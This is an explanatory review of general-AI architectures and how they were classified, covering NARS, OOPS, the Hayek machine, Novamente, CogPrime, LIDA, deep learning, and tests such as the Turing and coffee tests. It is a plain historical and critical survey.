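Wang (2012) used a different rule, in which the frequency is f₁f₂ and the confidence is f₁f₂c₁c₂. Grip's frequency is still 0.8, but the confidence falls to 0.6, equivalent to one and a half observations. The definition of evidence does not determine which rule is right. Wang first decided what the result should be when the premises were completely certain or completely unknown, then chose simple formulas that gave those results, but other formulas give them too.

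NARS can also draw less certain conclusions. If ravens are black and ravens are birds, it can infer that birds are black. Even when both premises are certain, the confidence of this conclusion is only 0.5, as if it rested on a single observation. If white swans then provide equally strong evidence against it, NARS combines the evidence, giving a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.67.

This approach copes well with contradictions. In classical logic, a program that accepts two contradictory statements can prove anything. NARS can combine two premises only if they share a term, so conflicting evidence about whether birds can swim does not affect its conclusion about whether water is a liquid.

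Ordinary probability theory can arguably do most of this already. Wang acknowledged that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities gives the same range for the frequency after new evidence. The larger difference is that NARS does not require all its beliefs to form one consistent set of probabilities, since a system short of time could not check their consistency anyway.

*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares the 2001 deduction rule with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which Goertzel and colleagues had developed partly in response to NARS. If a system has little information about how common ravens and black things are, the two methods give the same product of frequency and confidence for a deduction, which is 0.6 in Grip's case. The match is looser for guesses like the one about birds, where two certain premises give 1 under PLN's simplified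 formula and 0.5 under NARS.

These formulas are a sensible way to weigh evidence, but they are far from a general intelligence. A complete system would also have to get its statements from the world and decide which of millions of possible inferences to make next. Pennachin and Goertzel cited no experiment in which NARS had learned to do this across many domains.

### OOPS: searching for programs

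OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, searches for a program that solves a given problem. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* builds on a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Some programs never finish, so the search gives every possible program a limited share of the total running time, equal to a probability set in advance. A program with a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the time. If no program succeeds, the search doubles the total time and tries again.

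Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that each program's share depends on its estimated value for reaching the goal. In Schmidhuber's paper, the share depends on the probabilities, although a program can change the probabilities of its own later instructions as it runs.

OOPS also permanently stores each working program for reuse. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest solution and the other half on new programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far but may call or copy any stored code. If the old solutions don't help, OOPS loses only about half its time.

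Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that the General Problem Solver could solve with a few discs. After a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve it for more than three discs. Schmidhuber then gave it easier tasks before the puzzle, such as writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s.

| Time since the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Under a second | A program that writes one 1 and one 2 |
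| About 0.3 days | A short program that works for any number of 1s and 2s |
| More than a day | A program for two discs |
| About 3 days | A ten-instruction program for three discs, which also works for any other number |
| About 4 days | All 60 tasks solved, including the puzzle with 30 discs |

The shortest solution for 30 discs has 1,073,741,823 moves. OOPS could solve it because it searched for a program that generated the moves, and that program is as short for 30 discs as for 3. Conventional planning programs, which searched through the moves themselves, tended to fail above 15 discs.

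The easier tasks helped because both series need a program that calls itself. The Hanoi program began by raising the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made the rest of the program easier to find. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

Schmidhuber still gave OOPS a lot of help. He provided instructions for moving a disc and for swapping the roles of the pegs, made the most relevant instructions more probable, and chose a training task that happened to teach OOPS what it needed. But OOPS, unlike the General Problem Solver, did not have to be told which disc to deal with first, and it used what it had learned on one problem to solve another.

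Extending this to larger problems would be very hard. OOPS had 73 instructions to choose from, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible programs of ten instructions, and each further instruction multiplies the number by 73. Reuse helps only if the next solution is close to an earlier one. Schmidhuber also expected useful pieces of code to become harder to find as more solutions accumulated. Pennachin and Goertzel considered the result "no small achievement" but thought scaling it up to AGI would be a huge task.

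### The Hayek machine and its replication

In Holland's classifier systems, simple rules compete to act by bidding, and rules that contribute to a success can then bid more. These systems often performed badly, partly because rules could earn credit without helping. Eric Baum tried to fix this with strict property rights in his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

Its agents can each carry out a simple action, and they bid in an auction for the right to act next. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and sells the right to the next winner. If the last move in a task earns 100, an agent that can make that move might bid 90 for its turn. The agent that set up the move receives the 90, so it can afford to bid 80 for its own turn. The money thus reaches agents that acted long before the reward. Successful agents can create new ones, and the system removes useless ones.

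Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle in which the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. They reported a set of five agents that could solve it for a stack of any height. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, "the chapter authors" could replicate the results only up to five blocks. The paper they cite is *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, although their wording sounds as if they had done the work themselves.

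Kwee and colleagues found Hayek difficult to reproduce and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". When they put in Baum and Durdanovic's five agents by hand, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts and 30 within 1,000. Progress was much slower when they let those agents copy themselves, probably because the copies kept outbidding the originals. When the system had to find its own agents, it typically got no further than five blocks.

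The agents could therefore represent a general solution, but the system could not find one reliably. This does not prove the original results wrong, because Kwee and colleagues had changed some details, such as giving a fixed reward instead of a larger one for taller stacks. But a method that works only with very careful tuning is a poor basis for a machine that must deal with unfamiliar problems by itself.

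*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version of this idea that uses Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The paper proves that the system as a whole behaves optimally when no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The proof does not guarantee that a large system will reach that state in a reasonable time.

### Novamente: why not connect separate modules?

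Each of these approaches seemed to do some things well, so Pennachin and Goertzel wanted to combine them. The easiest way would be to make each one a separate module and pass results between them. They rejected this because the approaches were "too different in too many ways".

For example, suppose a neural network recognises ravens in pictures and passes the label "raven" to a reasoning module, which works out that the bird is probably a crow because there are no ravens in that area. The reasoning module has no obvious way to correct the network, because the network's knowledge of ravens consists of thousands of connection strengths, so the two modules can share their answers but not what they have learned.

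In Novamente, different processes worked on the same network of nodes and links. A rule of uncertain logic uses the numbers attached to some nodes and links to calculate the numbers for others. This is similar to the way activity spreads through a neural network, so the same data could serve both. Novamente's design had about two dozen processes, roughly a quarter of them logical. The disadvantage was that its builders could not simply borrow existing methods and had to "reinvent" most of them to fit the common network.

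Novamente grew out of the system that Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had worked on. That system followed the human brain and mind more closely, but its builders gradually moved away from this approach because other methods ran more efficiently on their computers.

When Pennachin and Goertzel wrote their chapter, the Novamente design was complete on paper, but they had programmed only about a quarter of it. Their company Biomind was using that part to analyse data on genes and proteins. They planned to finish the rest and then teach the system to answer users' questions and organise information. The result, they wrote, "will be an autonomous AGI system". Biomind's work could not show that the full system would be an AGI, because analysing genetic data was a specialised task and most of the processes that were supposed to work together did not exist yet.

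Later events have also weakened their case against separate modules. Large language models now use search engines, calculators and other separately built programs by exchanging ordinary text with them. This works well when one component is already fairly general. Pennachin and Goertzel could reply that text serves as the common representation they said was necessary, although tools such as calculators did not have to be redesigned for it.

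### The designs of Voss and Yudkowsky

Peter Voss's a2i2 design used several learning methods in a single neural network. Some resembled "neural gas", a method in which units spread out like a gas to cover the data. The system's first inputs were the images and sounds of a Windows computer, where it could also take simple actions.

Voss believed in 2002 that existing hardware was good enough for AGI, given the right design. He wanted a system that learned continuously, kept changing the layout of its network and left language until later, and he criticised the field's "overwhelming focus on back-propagation". Large language models instead have a fixed layout, learn mostly by backpropagation before anyone uses them, and began with language. Voss's design choices were therefore not necessary for a broad range of abilities. His complaint that such systems adapt slowly still partly applies, because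 their connection strengths generally stay the same while people use them.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided a mind into five levels, each built on the one before:

1. Code, which does roughly the job that neurons do in a brain.
2. Sensory modalities, such as sight or an entirely new sense suited to a machine.
3. Concepts, which the system forms by noticing what several experiences have in common. After seeing tomatoes and fire engines, it could form the concept "red" and use it to recognise red things or to imagine a red elephant.
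4. Thoughts, which combine concepts for one occasion, as a sentence combines words.
5. Deliberation, a series of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans something.

Yudkowsky hoped that such a system would eventually improve its own code. He thought designs too close to the human brain, including neural networks, might be unable to make full use of this advantage. His theory explained how the levels could fit together, but he had not built a system to test whether they did.

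### What became of the chapter's forecasts

Pennachin and Goertzel thought it plausible that people could create AGI between about 2030 and 2050 by copying a human brain into a computer in complete detail. They took the dates from Ray Kurzweil, who had projected improvements in computers and brain scanners. They suggested that a book on AGI written around 2025 might contain detailed papers on this approach.

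The period has not started yet, but brain simulation is still far behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and others have run simplified simulations based on it. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what each neuron does. Detailed papers on simulating brains now exist, as Pennachin and Goertzel expected, but the most general AI systems did not come from this work.

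They also thought a different classification would probably seem more natural in ten years. Their forecast came true after seven years, when Goertzel's 2014 survey sorted the field into four families of design. This is a weak test of the forecast, because Goertzel was one of the two people who made it.

Pennachin and Goertzel's most interesting suggestion was that AGI might come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here". People still disagree about whether anyone has achieved AGI, but large language models are far more general than any system in the book. The survey had a category for neural networks, so the methods behind these models were not totally unrelated, but none of its examples involved training one large network to predict enormous amounts of text. Pennachin and Goertzel also allowed for one of the book's approaches succeeding, several succeeding, or AGI remaining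 hypothetical, so the possibilities they listed covered almost every outcome.

Goertzel was more specific in public talks. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a beneficial transition to machines more intelligent than people, and that he now said seven years remained. The forecast applied only if people really tried, so when no such transition had happened by 2016, Goertzel could say that nobody had made the effort he had in mind.

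Pennachin and Goertzel rightly welcomed cheaper computing power, writing that "one can never have enough CPU cycles". They also thought ordinary desktop machines might run AGI software comfortably within 10 or 20 years. Desktop computers can now run small language models, but the strongest models need data centres.

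## The 2014 survey: four families of design

Goertzel's 2014 survey sorted AGI designs into four families: symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist. Seven years earlier, Pennachin and Goertzel had sorted AGI projects into eight approaches. The four families differ mainly in where a machine's abstract thinking should come from. Builders of symbolic systems put in symbols and rules directly. Builders of emergentist systems connect many simple units and hope that abstract thinking will emerge from their interactions. Hybrid systems combine the two methods. Universalists start with a mathematical agent that would succeed with unlimited computing power and try to scale it down until it can run on a real computer.

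Of the four families, only the universalist one was new. *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) had already divided the field into cognitivist (symbolic), emergent and hybrid systems, and Włodzisław Duch and colleagues made nearly the same division at the first AGI conference in 2008. Goertzel and several colleagues adopted this division in *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010), with a separate category for robots that learn as infants do.

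The survey seems to have reached Japanese readers first. In May 2014, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published an article by Goertzel with the same title in *Artificial Intelligence* Vol. 29 No. 3, seven months before the English version came out.

Goertzel was also finishing a very long book about his own design, CogPrime. The September 2013 draft of *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) reviews individual symbolic, emergentist and hybrid systems, and most of the verdicts below come from it.

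### Symbolic designs

Soar, ACT-R and Cyc are the best-known symbolic systems. They typically copy what they need from a large long-term memory into a small working memory, and one central process controls perception, thought and action. Goertzel and colleagues also put SNePS and Wang's NARS in this family. Researchers had been developing SNePS, a reasoning system, for more than thirty years but had not used it for anything large or practical.

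The 2014 survey found no theoretical limit to what symbolic systems could do, since a symbol system can carry out any computation. In practice, it found them weak at learning, creativity, and remembering events and associations, and decades of work had not fixed this. It suggested that symbolic components might still be useful inside a hybrid system.

This seems broadly fair. By then Soar had gained a memory for events and a way to learn from rewards, both of which the book describes as weak. A more telling problem is that most cognitive architectures, including many outside the symbolic family, could not transfer what they had learned from one task to another. Their developers demonstrated each new skill with a separate model and its own settings.

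### Emergentist designs

Emergentists expect symbols and reasoning to develop from simpler processes. Some model the brain closely, while others build robots that explore the world like babies. Emergentist designs include Jeff Hawkins's hierarchical temporal memory, which imitates the layout of the human cortex, and DeSTIN, which Itamar Arel and colleagues developed at the University of Tennessee.

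DeSTIN's design has three linked hierarchies, for perception, action and reward. Suppose it controls a robot whose camera produces a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The bottom layer of the perception hierarchy has 64 nodes, each receiving input from a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Above it are layers of 16 nodes, 4 nodes and 1 node.

Each node learns a set of typical patterns by grouping similar inputs. It then keeps a list of beliefs about which pattern is present, and updates them with a version of this formula:

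> b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s), with the sum running over every earlier pattern s

Here b(s) is the node's earlier belief in pattern s, a is advice from the node above, o is the new input, and b′(s′) is the new belief in pattern s′. The sum gives the node's prediction. The first factor measures how well the input fits.

A full cycle would go roughly like this:

1. A node near the edge of the picture knows two patterns, "edge of a ball" and "empty background". The node above has detected a ball rolling that way, so the lower node expects the ball with probability 0.8.
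2. The picture is blurred. The pixels would have a probability of 0.3 if the ball were there and 0.6 if it were not. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the ball and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the background, so the node now believes in the ball with probability 0.67. Without the advice, it would have started from 0.5 and ended at 0.33.
3. The node passes its beliefs up, and the node above treats them as its own input. By the top layer, the picture has become a short summary, such as a ball approaching from the left.
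4. The action hierarchy uses the summary to choose a movement, and the robot reaches left.
5. The robot catches the ball and earns a reward of 1. The reward hierarchy had predicted 0.4, so the movement went better than expected, and DeSTIN becomes more likely to choose it in similar situations.

In practice, DeSTIN's developers worked mostly on the perception hierarchy and tested it on tasks such as recognising images.

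Goertzel and colleagues thought that emergentist systems were good at finding patterns in large amounts of sensory data and at learning from rewards, but that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language from them. They still believed the approach "gets something fundamentally right", because they too expected intelligence to emerge from the interaction of simpler parts.

### Universalist designs

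Hutter's AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine are the main universalist designs. Researchers can prove results about them, but the ideal agent is very far from anything that runs. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime*, contrasted AIXI, a theoretical design, with a system meant for computers of the time.

Some universalists have tried to make the theory practical. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation to AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. The program considered only a family of simple prediction rules based on recent events, rather than every computable environment as AIXI does. It also sampled some possible futures instead of calculating them all. Without being told the rules, it learned to play noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a small version of Pac-Man.

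Few programs could learn all of these from scratch, so the result is some evidence that the theory can guide practical work. But the games were tiny, and most of the savings came from restricting what the agent could believe about the world. Doing that for a kitchen or an office seems to require deciding in advance what matters there, and AIXI was meant to make that kind of preparation unnecessary.

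### LIDA: a hybrid built around attention

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built LIDA on a theory by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Baars compared the mind to a theatre in which many specialised processes work in the dark and compete for a single spotlight. Whatever wins the spotlight becomes available to all of them at once. Baars called this the global workspace and used it to explain consciousness. The L in LIDA stands for "learning" and was added to the name of IDA, Franklin's earlier program, which negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by email.

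Suppose LIDA controls a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital. The robot is rolling down a corridor when a door starts to open:

1. **Perception.** Detectors respond to movement and a rattling noise. These activate the concepts "door opening" and "wheels" in the robot's perceptual memory.
2. **Interpretation.** The concepts enter a workspace and bring back related memories. Last week a bed came quickly out of this door.
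3. **Attention.** Small programs called attention codelets each look for one kind of thing, such as danger. One of them gathers the door, the noise and the memory into a coalition with an activation of 0.9. Another puts forward the low battery, with 0.4. The first coalition wins.
4. **Broadcast.** LIDA sends the winning coalition to all its memories. Each can learn from it, for example by strengthening the link between this door and beds.
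5. **Action.** Procedural memory contains schemes, which state what an action should achieve in a given context. "If something may cross the path, stop, and there will be no collision" matches the broadcast, so LIDA selects it and its motor system applies the brakes.

Franklin, Baars and Tamas Madl estimated in 2011 that one such cycle takes a person between 260 and 390 milliseconds, and that cycles overlap. Longer thinking, such as planning a new route around a closed ward, would take many cycles.

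LIDA is a hybrid because activation spreads through its perceptual memory somewhat as it does through a neural network, while its schemes resemble the rules of a symbolic program. It explains how a system could decide what to think about next, which many designs leave vague. But most published work with LIDA reproduced particular psychological findings or described parts of the theory. A good model of attention does not by itself give a robot anything worth attending to, so people still had to supply most of the detectors, codelets and schemes.

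### CogPrime: a process for each kind of memory

CogPrime descends from Novamente, and its processes likewise share a network of nodes and links, called the AtomSpace. Programmers were building CogPrime in OpenCog, which is open-source software. Goertzel thought that a general system needs several kinds of memory and that no single method suits them all.

| Kind of knowledge | Main process |
|---|---|
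| Facts | PLN, an uncertain logic |
| How to do things | MOSES, which evolves small programs |
| Sights and sounds | DeSTIN |
| Past and imagined events | Simulation in an internal model of the world |
| What deserves attention | ECAN, which distributes attention like money |
| Goals | PLN and ECAN together |

To choose an action, CogPrime uses statements of the form "context and procedure lead to goal", each with an estimated probability. The second volume of the book follows an imaginary CogPrime robot that someone asks to build something with blocks that they have never seen before. Using some of the first volume's examples and some invented numbers, the cycle might go like this:

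1. DeSTIN turns the camera picture into patterns that stand for blocks and for a person, Bob. Other software turns Bob's request into nodes and links.
2. The request activates the goal of surprising Bob. ECAN gives more attention to "blocks" and "surprise", which pass some of it to related ideas, such as towers. "Tower" passes some on to "snake", because both are long and thin.
3. CogPrime knows how to build a plain tower, which would stand up with probability 0.95. But Bob has seen many towers, and PLN estimates the chance of surprising him at 0.1. If the two are independent, the procedure has a 0.095 chance of success.
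4. MOSES combines parts of old procedures into new ones, and the simulation tests them. A tower with a snake's head has a 0.7 chance of standing and a 0.8 chance of surprising Bob, or 0.56 overall.
5. The robot builds the snake tower, watches Bob's reaction and adjusts its estimates.

This describes how a finished CogPrime should behave. In 2013 OpenCog contained only part of the design, and its programmers were still shifting their work from characters in virtual worlds to a small humanoid robot.

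### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel thought the "secret sauce" missing from AI was cognitive synergy, in which different mental processes help one another past the points where each would get stuck alone. He considered this, rather than the list of methods, CogPrime's original contribution.

Suppose MOSES has produced 2,000 candidate procedures for Bob's surprise and the simulation needs 30 seconds to test each one. Testing them all would take nearly 17 hours. MOSES has only the test results, so it cannot identify the hopeless candidates in advance. But PLN has access to the candidates in the AtomSpace, and it infers from facts about earlier buildings that anything with a ball at the base will probably fall over. If this rules out 95 percent of the candidates, testing the remaining 100 takes 50 minutes.

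PLN gets stuck too. To prove that a long block will balance on a narrow one, it might have to explore thousands of chains of inference about weight and friction. The simulation can put one block on the other and show whether it falls.

As in Novamente, each process has to take account of how the others represent knowledge, so the processes cannot be separate modules that only exchange answers. Their help also has to arrive quickly enough to be useful. In the example, PLN can rule out balls at the base only because it has access to MOSES's unfinished work.

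Marvin Minsky had already argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* that a versatile machine would have to use several kinds of representation at once, so that each could make up for what the others lacked. Goertzel added the claim that the parts must be tightly connected.

### Why combining methods guarantees nothing

A critic can accept that different methods have different weaknesses and still doubt that combining them will produce general intelligence. The methods might all be bad at the same thing, such as inventing a useful new concept. They can also make each other worse. If PLN wrongly concludes that Bob dislikes snakes, it will rule out the best candidate, and MOSES would have done better without PLN's help. And each extra process takes time that the system could have spent on the problem.

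Goertzel and colleagues agreed with part of this. They wrote that a loose collection of components would not work, "no matter how sensible the architecture", but they expected a tightly connected one to do better, for two reasons. The parts of the brain seem to influence one another constantly, as the organs of a body do. The world is also tightly connected. What a person says about a tower, for example, depends on how it looks and who built it, so a mind that keeps language, vision and social knowledge apart will miss things. The researchers had a formal definition of cognitive synergy but thought the best test was to build the system.

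The argument from the brain shows at most that some integrated system can be intelligent. It does not show that PLN, MOSES and DeSTIN are the right parts, and evolution had a very long time to adjust the brain's parts to each other. The idea is also hard to refute, because Goertzel explained the absence of AGI partly by saying that nobody had yet integrated the components correctly, and he could say this about any hybrid that fails. Newell and Simon's claim that some symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence had the same problem.

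Better evidence for synergy came in 2017 from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games. It combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network guided the search, the search found better moves than the network had suggested, and the network then trained on those moves. The combination played far better than the network alone. But AlphaGo Zero used only two processes for one kind of problem, whereas CogPrime needed several to work together on every kind of problem.

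### What changed between 2007 and 2014

The older categories correspond to the newer ones roughly as follows:

| 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic | Symbolic |
| Symbolic, with uncertainty | Symbolic |
| Neural networks | Emergentist |
| Evolutionary | No family of its own; CogPrime uses evolution as one component |
| Artificial life | Closest to emergentist |
| Program search | Closest to universalist |
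| Embedded | Closest to emergentist, which includes robots that learn as infants do |
| Integrative | Hybrid |

The new scheme is tidier than the 2007 categories, which overlapped, because the four families are at least defined on the same basis. It also includes Hutter's work among the designs, whereas the 2007 chapter had discussed that work separately from its eight approaches.

The boundaries between the families are vague. Duch called ACT-R a hybrid because activation spreads through its memory, while Goertzel and colleagues listed it as symbolic. "Hybrid" can also cover nearly any system with two kinds of parts. Wang prefers to sort projects by strategy. Some researchers build separate abilities and then connect them, some design the whole architecture before its modules, and others start from one core technique and extend it. Wang's own NARS and a large neural network belong to the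 same group under this scheme because both rely on one technique throughout, although they have little else in common.

Other researchers have found Goertzel's families useful. Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama compared logicist, emergentist and universalist approaches in *The Artificial Scientist* (2021), asking which might produce a machine that does science. They concluded that building one would take a unified or hybrid approach.

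The systems had changed less than the classification. In 2007 most of the designs were unfinished and none had proved successful. In *From here to AGI*, also from 2014, Goertzel and Gino Yu wrote that complex architectures aimed at AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". The field had gained conferences, a journal and more detailed plans, but Goertzel could not point to a system that had learned a wide range of unrelated tasks. He also thought researchers lacked agreed ways to measure partial progress, so even if a system was further along than it looked, its builders could not have shown this.

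### The place of deep learning

By the time the journal accepted the survey in March 2014, neural networks with many layers had produced two striking results. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the correct category out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. In 2013, a DeepMind program that played Atari games outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games it tried, and an expert human player on three.

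Deep learning fits under emergentist designs in the survey, which has no separate family for it. CogPrime would use it only for "low-level sensorimotor knowledge", and one of Goertzel's main claims about the design was that a deep learning system, such as DeSTIN, could handle this effectively. Logic and evolved programs would do the more abstract work.

This was a reasonable reading of the ImageNet result, which concerned only perception. It fits the Atari result less well, because there a single network, trained as a whole, took in the screen and estimated how good each action would be. DeSTIN's designers had planned separate hierarchies for perceiving and for evaluating actions. The ImageNet network also learned differently. DeSTIN's nodes mostly grouped their own inputs, whereas the ImageNet team used backpropagation to adjust every layer towards the right answer, with 1.2 million labelled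 pictures and two graphics processors. That was the method that kept improving as people added data and computing power.

The AGI community was paying attention to these developments, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, gave a keynote at the 2014 AGI Conference on 2 August. A month later, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google reported that a neural network with no grammar or dictionary could translate English into French slightly better than a standard statistical system, scoring 34.8 against 33.3 on the usual BLEU scale. The claim that nobody could get complex language out of a purely emergentist system was already becoming doubtful before the survey appeared in December.

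Goertzel correctly described what emergentist systems could do in 2013, but he treated their weakness in language and reasoning as a reason to give those jobs to other methods. Large language models have since refuted that view. They are emergentist in the survey's sense, because nobody programs in their grammar or rules of reasoning, and larger networks with more training overcame much of the weakness. Hardly anyone in mainstream AI predicted this either.

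### The surveyor's own design

Goertzel was reviewing a field in which he had a competitor, since his own CogPrime belonged to the hybrid family.

The book's survey chapter admits to a bias towards work relevant to CogPrime, though "not an overwhelming bias", and calls CogPrime the most thorough attempt so far at an architecture for advanced AGI. According to the contents pages, symbolic designs get about 7 pages, emergentist designs about 8, and hybrids about 22. The extra space for hybrids is not unfair in itself, because there were many to describe. But most of the emergentist pages are about DeSTIN, which CogPrime was going to use, so a reader who knew only this chapter would think DeSTIN was the most important neural system of its time.

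The verdicts show the bias more clearly. The chapter compares Soar with CogPrime on five points, and all five favour CogPrime, which has more kinds of learning, handles uncertainty better and includes methods for creativity. But Soar was a working system that had been in use for three decades, while CogPrime was mostly a design on paper. Goertzel and colleagues judged that most other hybrids connected their parts too loosely, and that the few with tight connections, such as Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, had learning methods that were too weak. They offered no experiment in which CogPrime did better than any of these systems.

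The classification itself is less open to suspicion, since Goertzel took most of it from researchers with no stake in OpenCog. But it makes hybrids look like the natural answer, because it describes symbolic systems as able to reason but not learn, and neural networks as able to learn but not reason. Combining the two is the obvious solution only if both weaknesses are permanent.

### Where the systems stand in 2026

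Of the systems in the survey, those that people still use have mostly changed their aims or taken in newer methods.

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soar and ACT-R | Researchers still use both, mainly for agents and psychological models |
| DeSTIN | Development stopped; Arel went on to co-found Osaro, which applies deep learning to industrial robots |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | Hawkins moved on to the Thousand Brains Project, whose software learns about objects by moving a sensor over them |
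| LIDA | Franklin died in 2023; colleagues and former students have continued the work on a small scale |
| CogPrime | Goertzel replaced it with a new design, OpenCog Hyperon |

The maintainers of the older OpenCog software now list PLN, the attention system and the original MOSES among its "fossils". These were three of the main processes meant to help one another in CogPrime. OpenCog calls the experiments educational and fun, and says they confirmed some design ideas but "turned out to be unworkable". Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that practice would validate or refute their ideas if OpenCog attracted enough money or volunteers. The ideas were never really validated or refuted, because nobody ever ran the complete design.

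Goertzel still pursues the approach through Hyperon, a largely new system that keeps the AtomSpace. Its developers have been writing new versions of PLN and the other processes. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the same network as everything else, so a program can examine and rewrite its own code. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had yet built a human-level AGI, or even produced a theory that could guide its design as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. Two years later, *OpenCog Hyperon* predicted that human-level AGI would "defy achievement" by language models or systems centred on them.

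Hyperon has competed with much larger projects. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest AGI projects, along with two efforts to simulate the brain. It found that the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The difference in computing power was probably even greater. This makes it hard to tell how much of OpenCog's slow progress was due to its design. But the large laboratories attracted much of their money by producing visible results, and OpenCog had fewer.

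In 2026 Goertzel released OmegaClaw, which he describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can easily chat with. It follows the pattern of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. Goertzel's team rebuilt the basic structure in MeTTa and used the AtomSpace as the agent's memory. As an example, he gives a long conversation with the agent about honesty and self-deception.

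Goertzel still maintains, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, that ChatGPT was amazing but "not an AGI architecture". Giving the OmegaClaw agent the same tasks with and without its AtomSpace memory could help test that view. A conversation about ethics cannot settle it, because language models already hold such conversations well on their own.

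## Tests for general intelligence, and why partial progress was hard to measure

In his 2014 survey, Goertzel concluded that it might be relatively straightforward to recognise a finished human-level AGI, for example by using the Turing test or by having a robot graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress were more controversial.

Recognising a finished AGI is hard because, for each of the four best-known tests, a narrow system might pass and a generally intelligent one could fail.

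### The Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Organisers of later contests often treated this forecast as a pass mark.

A program can fool judges in a Turing test without broad ability, even though they can ask about anything, because the conversation lasts only five minutes and the program can make excuses. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that could do nothing except chat, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which explained away the gaps in its knowledge and its odd English.

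A generally intelligent machine could fail Turing's test by being honest or by being too good at something. For example, a machine that immediately gave the right answer to a hard sum would reveal that it was a machine. In one of Turing's examples, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the machine waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is wrong by 100.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of young person. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent. The model's general abilities were the same in both cases, so the test largely measured how well it played a role.

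The Turing test is also of little use for tracking progress. Rohrer pointed out in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that researchers learn little from a pass-or-fail result about systems nowhere near passing. One remedy Rohrer discussed was to compare machines with typical people of different ages, which would give each machine a "cognitive age".

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, traces the remark to a *PC World* interview of 19 July 2007. People often credit Wozniak with the coffee test, though he was not proposing a test.

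Adams and colleagues turned this into a detailed test in their 2012 roadmap. The robot starts outside the front door of a home whose owner knows nothing about AI. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It also has to cope with having knocked on the wrong door, and to work out that a missing lid rules out using a percolator but not a drip pot.

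Adams and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to cheat on the coffee-making test. A robot could carry a database of every coffee machine ever made, but programming its movements for each machine in each kitchen would cost too much. They expected general learning skills to be the only economical solution.

That argument depends on cost, which can change. A company could record people making coffee in 100,000 homes and train a robot on the recordings. The robot might then be able to make coffee in most new kitchens, because they resemble the ones in the recordings, but still be unable to make toast. Driverless taxis are a real example. They handle many situations on the road that nobody scripted, but they can only drive.

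A general intelligence could fail the coffee test because it cannot physically do the task. A person who is paralysed from the neck down could not make the coffee, and neither could a language model without a robot to control. Robots are improving, and *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running list of milestones, includes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 from July 2026, which controls a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers. But the coffee test also requires the robot to plan, converse and recover from mistakes in a stranger's house.

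### The robot student

In 2012, Goertzel proposed his own test, in which a robot would enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and get a degree. A degree takes years, so the robot would have to remember what it learned in earlier courses. It might also have to use a laboratory and work with other students.

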